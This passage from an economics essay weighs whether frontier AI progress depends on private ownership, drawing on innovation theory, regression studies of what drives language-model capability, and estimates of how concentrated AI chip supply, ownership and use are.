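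Morozov also faults Benanav for following Brenner in treating competition between firms as the real source of invention. He says Google's rise owed a great deal to American control of communications networks. American power may well explain why the dominant search engine was American, but it does less to explain why search engines improved.

### Monopoly and competition

Economists have mostly asked how much competition among private firms is best for innovation, which is a narrower question than whether innovation needs private ownership. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because a new product partly replaces profits the monopolist already has. Suppose a company earns $4 billion from its current model, and a better one would earn $6 billion and cost $3 billion to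 develop. The company would spend $3 billion to gain $2 billion, so it declines. A newcomer has no existing profits to replace, so if it could earn $5 billion from the same model, it would go ahead.

Joseph Schumpeter had taken nearly the opposite view in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He argued that research is expensive and risky, and that a firm in a perfectly competitive market has no spare profit to pay for it and no hope of keeping the reward. Large firms with some protection from rivals have the profit and can hope to keep the reward. Their monopolies are temporary, because another innovator eventually destroys them.

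The two views are closer than they seem when a monopolist faces a potential rival. Suppose a newcomer's model would cut the monopolist's profit from $4 billion to $1 billion, and building first would keep the newcomer out. The monopolist now compares $1 billion if it doesn't build with $3 billion if it does ($6 billion less the cost), so it builds. Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but released its own only afterwards. That fits Arrow's account of a company protecting its existing business, although Google's managers also worried that false answers would embarrass the company.

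The economists Arrow and Schumpeter give little support to the view that innovation needs private owners. Arrow concluded that markets spend too little on research because inventors cannot stop others from using their discoveries, and that government or some other nonprofit body should fund part of it. Schumpeter expected invention to become routine work for teams of trained specialists, which he thought would make entrepreneurs dispensable. He also thought socialism could work.

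Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom, Richard Blundell and colleagues tried to reconcile the two effects in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). They compared the patents of about 300 British firms between 1973 and 1994 with the profit margins in their industries, taking thin margins as a sign of strong competition. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an upside-down U. They explained this by the gap between rivals. When firms are level, tougher competition makes standing still less profitable, so they innovate to pull ahead of each other. When one firm is far ahead, tougher competition shrinks the profit a follower could expect from catching up, so the follower stops trying.

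Several AI developers have been close together at the frontier, and Aghion and colleagues would expect competition to speed up innovation in that situation. But Aamir Hashmi repeated their analysis on American firms in 2013 and found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased. Both studies compared degrees of competition within capitalist economies, so they contain no evidence about how public laboratories would behave if they competed with one another.

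### How much of the value innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products. Nordhaus inferred this share from profits across the non-farm business economy, so it is an average, and a company that has recently moved ahead of its competitors keeps more for a while.

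A low share can stop a worthwhile project. Let V be the total value of a model to everyone, C the cost of developing it, and s the share of V that the developer keeps. Society gains if V is greater than C, but a private firm gains only if s × V is greater than C. Take a training run that costs $10 billion and yields $40 billion of value, of which the developer can keep 20 per cent:

- Society's gain is 40 − 10 = $30 billion.
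- The firm's result is 0.2 × 40 − 10 = −$2 billion.

If an AI model costs $10 billion to build and is worth $40 billion to society, a government that counted everyone's benefit would build it. A profit-seeking firm would not, because it would need to keep more than 25 per cent of that value, and Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep 2.2 per cent on average. At that rate, the model would have to be worth over $450 billion before a firm could recover its $10 billion.

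Private firms can also spend too much. Suppose whoever first builds a certain model will earn $10 billion from it, but $6 billion of that is profit taken from the sellers of existing models, and users gain nothing beyond what they pay for. The new value is then only $4 billion. Four companies enter the race, each with a one-in-four chance of winning, and each spends $2.4 billion:

- Each company expects 10 ÷ 4 − 2.4 = $0.1 billion in profit, so entering makes sense.
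- Together they spend 4 × 2.4 = $9.6 billion to create $4 billion of value, and society loses $5.6 billion.

One company working alone would have spent $2.4 billion and left society $1.6 billion better off. (The sum is a little unfair to races, because four attempts may succeed sooner than one and the losers usually learn something.)

In the first example, a public owner would build a model that a private firm would not. In the second, private owners put four times as much into the problem as a sensible public owner would, and they might well solve it earlier. So private ownership can make progress slower or faster than public ownership would, depending on how much of the value a developer keeps and how much it takes from rivals. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen measured both effects among American firms in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*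 (2013). They found that society's return on research was at least twice the firm's own, which suggests too little spending is the more common problem. Frontier AI may be an exception, since the race is unusually intense and the developers sell similar products.

### Unequal leaders and more equal followers

Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier model whole countries in *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* (2017). In their model, nobody can observe how hard entrepreneurs try, so entrepreneurs try hard only if success pays far better than failure. That requires a wide gap in incomes and little protection for those who fail. They call such a society "cutthroat" and one with smaller gaps and better protection "cuddly". In the model, new technology also spreads, after a delay, from the countries that develop it to the others.

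If every country were cuddly, the world's technology would advance slowly, and a large country would gain by becoming cutthroat. Once it did, the others would do better to stay cuddly and use its inventions. In the long run, all the countries grow at the same rate. The cutthroat country is richer, but people in the others may be better off because they are insured against failure.

If a country with a generous welfare state kept up with AI, that would therefore not prove that the whole world could adopt the same system and progress as fast. But the model assumes that effort depends on large rewards. Finnish economists Mika Maliranta, Niku Määttänen and Vesa Vihriälä replied to an early version in 2012 that the Nordic countries did not look less innovative than the United States. Protection against failure might even encourage people to take risks.

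The inequality in the model is also between entrepreneurs who succeed and entrepreneurs who fail. None of it comes from underpaying workers or taking anyone's writing, so the model does not support the exploitation claim. It supports the private-ownership claim only if public bodies cannot pay for success. But a government could offer a large prize for a scientific result or pay its best researchers millions, though voters might object.

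### Who accumulates computers

A simpler argument for capitalism starts from the scaling laws. More computing power requires more chips and data centres. Under capitalism, their owners receive the income from them, so anyone who expects AI to be profitable has a reason to buy more. A government could in theory spend a fifth of national income on them, but the official who proposed it would gain no more than any other citizen if it worked and might lose their career if it failed. On this argument, capitalist countries would therefore build up computing power faster. People who welcome rapid AI progress see this as an advantage of capitalism, while those who fear it see a reason to restrain capitalism.

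States accumulate capital too. China has invested around 40 per cent of its national income for two decades, and the state directs much of that investment. Officials also have motives besides personal income, such as prestige and fear of a rival state. The feudal lords Brenner described, for example, spent as much as they could on soldiers and weapons because other lords were doing the same. He called this political accumulation and considered it a drain on the economy, since weapons don't produce food. The same kind of rivalry would advance AI if it led states to build data centres.

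However, buying machines is easier than inventing better ones, and János Kornai's record of major innovations by economic system shows that planned economies were much worse at innovation than at investment. Timing also matters. When there was little evidence that scaling would work, OpenAI had to persuade only a few rich backers, while a finance ministry would probably have taken longer to convince. Now that the results are visible, a government needs much less foresight to fund a large model, though most public projects are still far smaller than private ones. The argument from accumulation is therefore better at explaining why private companies built large models first than at showing that progress would end without them.

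### Ownership and the direction of technology

Acemoglu's book with Simon Johnson, *Power and Progress* (2023), argues that powerful people choose the direction of technology according to their own interests and picture of the future. New machines raise wages when they give workers new tasks or make them more productive. They can also replace workers, sometimes with so little gain in productivity that the main effect is to move income from workers to owners. Acemoglu and Johnson call this "so-so automation" and give self-checkout tills as an example. They think AI companies have focused too much on replacing people, and want taxes, subsidies and stronger worker representation to turn research towards tools that help people do their jobs.

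In some historical cases, private owners gave up some productivity for control. Morozov notes the historian David Noble's finding that when factories automated machine tools, managers preferred methods that moved knowledge from the shop floor to the office, even when those methods were somewhat less efficient. Pasquinelli cites Andreas Malm's similar finding that British cotton mill owners switched from water power to steam, although steam was not cheaper, partly because it let them build in towns, where they could discipline workers more easily. Different owners might therefore have made faster progress by the usual measure of output per worker.

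AI may be harder to steer than a machine tool. A lathe programmed in the office is a different machine from one that a skilled worker sets by hand, but the same language model can help a clerk or replace one. Owners who wanted only to help clerks would still benefit from a model that reads and reasons better, and might train it in much the same way as owners who wanted to replace them. Their aim would have more effect on the products built on the model and on how much they were willing to spend on the next one.

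## Statistical studies of what drives capability

A new owner of AI might have plenty of money but lack the present companies' knowledge. A well-funded public laboratory could buy most of the capability if it comes mostly from compute, but less if it comes from methods that one company keeps to itself. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much each contributes, using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

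### How the study divides up the credit

The three researchers, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They adjusted the scores so that random guessing earns zero, and calculated training compute with the rule 6 × N × D. They then fitted a regression, which is a formula that predicts one quantity from several others:

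ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the model's score as a fraction and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50 per cent, −1.39 at 20 per cent and +1.39 at 80 per cent. Log-odds suit an exam because no model can score above 100 per cent, so each extra point is harder to gain near the top.

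The period effect is a bonus shared by all models released in the same period (there are three), so it captures methods that spread across the field. The developer effect is a bonus for coming from a particular company rather than a small developer. The remainder covers whatever is specific to one model, such as a lucky experiment or special training for a certain kind of task.

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The compute behind the best model in the data rose about 5,000-fold over the three periods. Since log₁₀(5,000) is 3.70, that adds 3.70 × 0.789 = 2.92. For a model that starts at 20 per cent:

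- 5,000 times the compute gives −1.39 + 2.92 = 1.53, a score of about 82 per cent.
- The shared methods of the last period, with no extra compute, give −1.39 + 0.69 = −0.70, a score of about 33 per cent.

The shared methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789), or about 7.5. This greatly reduces the compute needed to train a model of fixed ability, but it is small compared with a factor of 5,000.

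### How much compute explains at the frontier

The best model in the first period of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 per cent. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85 per cent. Mertens and colleagues split the improvement like this:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
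| The individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (parts rounded) | +2.5 |

The negative figure means that GPT-4.5 got less out of its compute, relative to OpenAI's usual standard, than Llama 2 did relative to Meta's. The increase in compute alone would have accounted for the whole improvement.

They also divided up each top model's score, and attributed 77 per cent of Llama 2's and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute. These shares are the basis for the headline figure in MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from their own research group, which attributes 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to scale alone. That figure applies to the scores of individual top models. Compute explains much less of the difference between models, at 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all 809. Developer effects explain 14 to 18 per cent by the main estimate, and as much as 34 per cent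 in some subsets of the data. Differences specific to individual models account for 47 per cent.

The comparison also has an odd starting point. Llama 2 was the best early model in the data, but OpenAI's GPT-4, released four months earlier, was considerably stronger. The change from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 therefore combines growth at the frontier with the gap between Meta and OpenAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a growth rate for frontier compute of about fivefold a year. At that rate, frontier compute would have risen about 13-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. That would add only 0.88 to the log-odds, against 0.69 for shared methods, so compute would still be the largest factor, but not by much.

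The estimated effect of compute is uncertain as well. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79, and shared methods added 0.80. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase in compute explains about two thirds of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. A 13-fold increase adds 0.52, less than shared methods add. Sixty-one models are too few for a firm estimate, but they are the ones most similar to frontier models.

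Shared progress also accounts for a large part of capability gains when estimated with a different method. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on a single capability scale, on which the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. To estimate how much capability compute adds when nothing else changes, they used three families of Llama models, within each of which Meta had varied the compute but kept the training recipe the same. They concluded that better methods and data would have added about 0.3 units a year with no growth in compute, which is more than half of the total.

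That means the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. But the estimates from the three families differed widely, at 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full uncertainty range is from no improvement to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this and similar estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50.

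Compute was probably the largest single cause of progress at the frontier up to early 2025, though "80 to 90 per cent" makes its lead sound much more certain than it is. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems, compute again contributed the most, although shared methods had the same effect as 11 times the compute, compared with 7.5 times on the original exam.

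OpenAI and some other companies don't publish their training compute, so the researchers took estimates for 16 models from a website, LifeArchitect.ai. Compute remained the largest factor when they left those models out. If GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of the estimated amount, compute's contribution in the table would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 but would still be the largest.

### What the developer contributes

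The firm claim predicts large developer effects at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues did find large effects, estimating that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. But Microsoft did not have the strongest models in this period, and the companies that competed for the lead had similar developer effects: 0.63 for Google, 0.74 for Anthropic, 0.81 for OpenAI and 0.89 for xAI. About twice the compute would make up the 0.26 gap between the highest and lowest of these.

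This finding is weak evidence against the idea that one company had a secret the others needed. The data contain few models from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, and the margins of error on those three companies' effects are nearly as large as the effects themselves. The data therefore don't rule out a real advantage of five or ten times.

Some of the largest apparent advantages may come from compute spent earlier on another model. Epoch AI points out that when a developer distils a small model from a larger one, analysts usually count only the small model's compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability using 3 per cent of the compute. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text generated by larger models, which may help explain its factor of 60.

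The same problem affects a result about small models. Mertens and colleagues report that among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 operations for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. They credit company know-how and shared methods about equally. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a much larger model it already owned and retraining what remained on the larger model's outputs. The 10^21.4 operations appear to cover only the retraining. A newcomer with Nvidia's method but no large model to start from could not have made Minitron with so little compute.

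Efficiency also varies widely within companies. Models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th percentile, even after the researchers accounted for developer and release period. A company with a dependable secret method would presumably get more consistent results. Part of the spread is deliberate, because developers tune some models for narrow purposes that the exam doesn't reward. On the mathematics problems, where specialised training helps most, the spread was 186-fold.

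### Methods that pay off only at scale

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that for the most important methods, the proportion saved varies with the size of the model.

The researchers started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, they trained small models and removed one improvement at a time. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements saved about eightfold, compared with the nearly 22-fold expected from multiplying their separate savings, so their effects partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for things the researchers could not test, such as better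 data, the total gain for small models was under 100-fold.

They then compared two designs at several sizes. The LSTM, the standard design before 2017, reads text one token after another, while the transformer that replaced it relates all the tokens in a passage to each other at once. To reach an easy target for prediction error, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. The advantage kept growing with size, and when the researchers extended the trend to a typical large model of 2023 they got:

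- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training text, which became important only in large models
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

These multiply to about 3,400 (3,360 before rounding). On a logarithmic scale, the first two items account for 88 per cent of it.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, explains how this can look like steady invention. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers adopt it in 2018, then invent nothing for seven years and only buy more compute, an analyst who compares each year's models with the old LSTM will report that methods improved tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar case in which efficiency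 grows 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM but does not grow at all against an ordinary transformer.

If this is right, published methods are worth much more to a rich developer than to a poor one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods brought perhaps a 20-fold gain to someone training a tiny model, but a gain of thousands-fold to developers at the frontier. A university could read the transformer paper immediately and still get little of the benefit. Money also helps with discovery, because a method that looks ordinary in a small test may be excellent in a large one, and only someone who can pay for the large test will find out. Compute therefore deserves more of the credit for progress, and shared methods less, which strengthens the claim that progress depends on investment.

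The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended the LSTM's trend across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute, an extrapolation Epoch AI calls heroic. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate. The finding that the advantage grows with size is fairly secure within the range of the experiments, but the figure of 352 is much less secure. Mertens and colleagues looked for a change over time in the effect of extra compute and found no statistically significant one, but their data begin years after the switch to transformers, so they could not have seen the effect of that switch.

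### Better data and later training

Scale can't explain all the measured progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving in a recent year without much growth in training compute, and suspects better data was the reason. Beren Millidge had already argued for this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports the idea with an experiment. The researchers picked one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them. Newer text was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and newer recipes a 3.7-fold increase. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

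The materials in this experiment were available to everyone, so a public laboratory could have made the same 15-fold gain. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less in large models, which have room to learn from both good and poor text. They also think improvements in model design contributed more than their figure of 3.7 indicates, because many of these improvements stopped large training runs from breaking down. The experiment also leaves out the material companies pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and practice tasks, according to Epoch AI, and they don't publish most of this material.

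Much of that spending goes into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as a correct answer. Mertens and colleagues hardly cover this kind of training. They excluded ten reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering, because they had no data on how much compute those models use while reasoning. With these models included, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

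The omission grew more serious after their data ended. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvement from later training. An analyst who counted only the base model's compute would miss OpenAI's heavy spending on reinforcement learning and conclude that it had improved its models without spending any more on computing.

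*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours on how performance changes as reinforcement learning compute increases. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. Most details of the training method affected how fast a model approached its ceiling, but some methods had lower ceilings than others, and a developer using one of those cannot catch up just by adding compute. Know-how therefore matters more here than in the formulas for pretraining, but it need not belong to one company, since the researchers published a good method along with their results. With a good method, they could use small runs to predict the results of larger ones.

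Reinforcement learning also depended on earlier scaling. Millidge points out that a model must succeed some of the time before it can receive any reward to learn from, and small early models seldom did. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved. Hardly anyone could have achieved that gain without first paying for a large base model.

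The newest evidence comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined for 11 weeks. METR's findings, published in November 2026, were that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI in their own work, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, though it called that share very uncertain. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

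METR was explaining a change in the speed of progress, and Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. Running AI assistants also takes a lot of computing, which isn't counted in a model's training compute. Still, the finding weakens any forecast based on training compute alone, and it supports the claim that the firm matters better than anything in the data up to 2025. If a company's best research assistant is a model it hasn't released, its rivals have to use a worse one, and a small lead could widen. So far the evidence covers only one company, and its rivals may be getting a similar boost from their own models.

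### Compute as somebody's decision

The MIT data record what developers chose to do, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how those choices can bias a regression. A company usually tests its methods on small models before deciding how much compute to give a large one. If it uses a lot of compute only when the tests go well, its largest models will have both the most compute and the best methods, and a regression will attribute some of the methods' effect to compute. The bias can also go the other way, because a company with superior methods might beat its rivals with a modest model and see no reason to pay for a bigger one.

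Whitfill ran simulations in which data efficiency truly improved by 45 per cent a year. The usual analysis gave an estimate of 16.5 per cent when better methods went with more training data and 93 per cent when they went with less. A rough comparison with controlled experiments suggested that one well-known estimate of algorithmic progress was nine times too high. Mertens and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their developer effects absorb any advantage a company has in all its models, but those effects can't correct for a company that gives its better ideas more compute.

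The regression compares models as if they had the same compute, but compute is what ownership is most likely to change, so better statistics would not remove the difficulty for the ownership question. Suppose a public laboratory and a private company use identical methods, but the company's investors pay for 1,000 times as much compute. If the laboratory's model scores 20 per cent, the company's will score about 73 per cent. The developer effect would be the same for both, so a careless reader could conclude that who built the model made no difference, even though the investors' money accounts for the whole gap.

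The data also include no public laboratory with a frontier-sized budget, so they can't be used to compare public and private ownership at that scale. Nearly all the major developers in the study were private companies raising money in the same few capital markets. The small developers, many of them non-profits, got less from their compute than the major ones did, but being small and being a non-profit went together, so nobody can tell from these figures which one explains the difference.

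The studies show that a developer needs an enormous amount of compute to build a frontier model, and that several companies with enough of it have reached similar results. This supports the investment claim and counts against the firm claim, at least up to early 2025. It leaves the private-ownership claim open, because a regression on finished models can't show whether a government or a non-profit would have paid for as much compute, or as soon.

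## How concentrated AI development is

The leading AI developers share most of their suppliers, even though the top of the industry looks competitive. One firm designs most AI chips, another manufactures nearly all the best ones, and a third builds the machines that print them. AI development is therefore more concentrated at some stages of production than at others.

### Machines, factories and chip designs

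Chip makers use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography. Analysts estimate that the Dutch company ASML has about 90 per cent of the market for lithography machines (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *Chip machine maker ASML booms amid supply crunch*). The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML makes EUV machines.

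ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that current supply plans would fall short of demand over the next two years, according to Mint's *AI’s Biggest Boom Set To Face Major Reality Check*. Customers were already eager to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other firms design. In the second quarter of 2026 it took a record 72.5 per cent of the world's revenue from such contract manufacturing, according to the research firm TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). TSMC's share had already risen from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025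 (Evertiq, *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share*, 2026).

These percentages cover all chips, including those for phones and cars, so they understate how much AI relies on TSMC. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including those of Nvidia and its rival AMD.

Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centres, account for much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Nobody publishes a count of all these chips, so the estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, which uses company revenue, financial filings and analysts' reports to infer how many each designer has sold.

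### Who owns the chips

Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity.

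Epoch AI estimates these figures by dividing the number of chips sold among buyers. Nvidia has said that its five largest customers provide slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that share between the five using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending, and it credits Google and Amazon with the chips they design for themselves. The result is approximate. Another Epoch AI summary puts the five companies' share at about two thirds, up from about 60 per cent, so the rise is more certain than the exact level. The conversion into H100-equivalents also uses each chip's theoretical maximum speed, which chips don't always reach in use.

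Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms more weight. A market with one seller scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. The 2023 merger guidelines from American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

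Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate for each hyperscaler. With a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, the calculation is:

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5 | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25 | 127 |
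| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| All five | 14.25 | 71.25 | 1,239 |

The other owners add little to the index. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is probably the sixth largest owner, with about 4.3 per cent. Even if companies of its size owned all the remaining chips, they would add only about 120 points, and the index would stay below 1,400.

By this standard, ownership of AI chips is only moderately concentrated, but concentration rises at each earlier stage of the supply chain. Chip design scores at least 3,600 from Nvidia's share alone, contract manufacturing scores about 5,350, and the EUV machines used to make the chips score the maximum of 10,000.

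### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). In the ownership figures, a rented chip counts as belonging to the company that rents it out.

A developer that rents computing power doesn't have to finance a data centre, and it can change suppliers when a contract ends. But the owner decides whom to rent to and at what price, and may be a competitor. Google rents chips to Anthropic while building rival models. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI (now part of SpaceX), and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year.

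That deal appears in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which estimated in May that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) published fuller estimates for the same date:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
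|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of world compute depends on how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running, since chips take weeks or months to install. If the delay was three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38 per cent of them. If it was six months, about 12 million were running and the share was 51 per cent. The five developers therefore probably, though not certainly, used less than half of world compute.

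The quality of the evidence also differs between developers. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts into an estimated number of chips using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives nearly the same number. For Anthropic, the main source is a memo to OpenAI's investors in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta rest on rough guesses that each laboratory gets about half of its parent company's chips.

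The HHI depends heavily on how the market is defined. If the market is the compute of these five developers, the HHI is about 2,200, which indicates high concentration. If the market is all AI compute in operation, taken as 16 million, the five contribute only about 325 to the index. This larger market includes compute used to choose advertisements and posts for Google's and Meta's users, compute used by smaller developers, and compute for image, biology and robotics models. Much of that hardware could train a frontier model if somebody outbid its present users. A new public laboratory might therefore not have to wait for new chip factories, though outbidding Meta's advertising business would be expensive.

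The five developers may soon use a larger share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and these growth rates continued, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five.

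Owning many chips has not been enough to produce a leading model. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft and Amazon are the second- and third-largest owners of AI chips, but their own labs appear much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. Owning chips has not been necessary either, since OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with rented ones.

### Models, customers and revenue

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, or 91.6 per cent. Companies and universities built five together, a university alone built one, and other organisations built two. OpenAI built 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or were widely cited, so it does not include every model.

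AI development extends beyond the frontier. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, counts four companies that could plausibly claim to have had the world's best model at some point in the previous two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. All four are private-sector developers, and no university had comparable compute.

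Revenue has shifted quickly between the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic's revenue was about $4.5 billion and OpenAI's was about $13 billion. During the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by early March, according to a report that Goldstein and Salib cite. These figures overstate Anthropic's relative revenue, because it counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while in 2025 OpenAI counted only a fifth of what customers paid for its models through Microsoft. Even so, OpenAI's early lead of nearly three to one disappeared too quickly to have been secure.

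Suppliers, meanwhile, depend on a few customers. CoreWeave received 45 per cent of its revenue in early 2026 from one customer and 20 per cent from another, and Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI. A large buyer can bargain for lower prices and could ruin a supplier by leaving. A company's market share therefore doesn't by itself determine how much power it has over the companies it deals with.

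### Why AI markets concentrate

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would split it into Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Large fixed costs can concentrate AI development in a few companies. Training a model costs the same whether one person uses it or a billion do, while answering each extra question is cheap. A second company that trains its own model has to pay the fixed cost again.

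The economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra apply this reasoning to AI in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). They describe fierce competition between developers today, but expect economies of scale to reduce the number of firms. Economies of scope also favour fewer firms, because one general model can serve programmers, lawyers and schools. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip towards a single leader, and that companies that own both models and cloud computing could use their position in one business to gain an advantage in the other.

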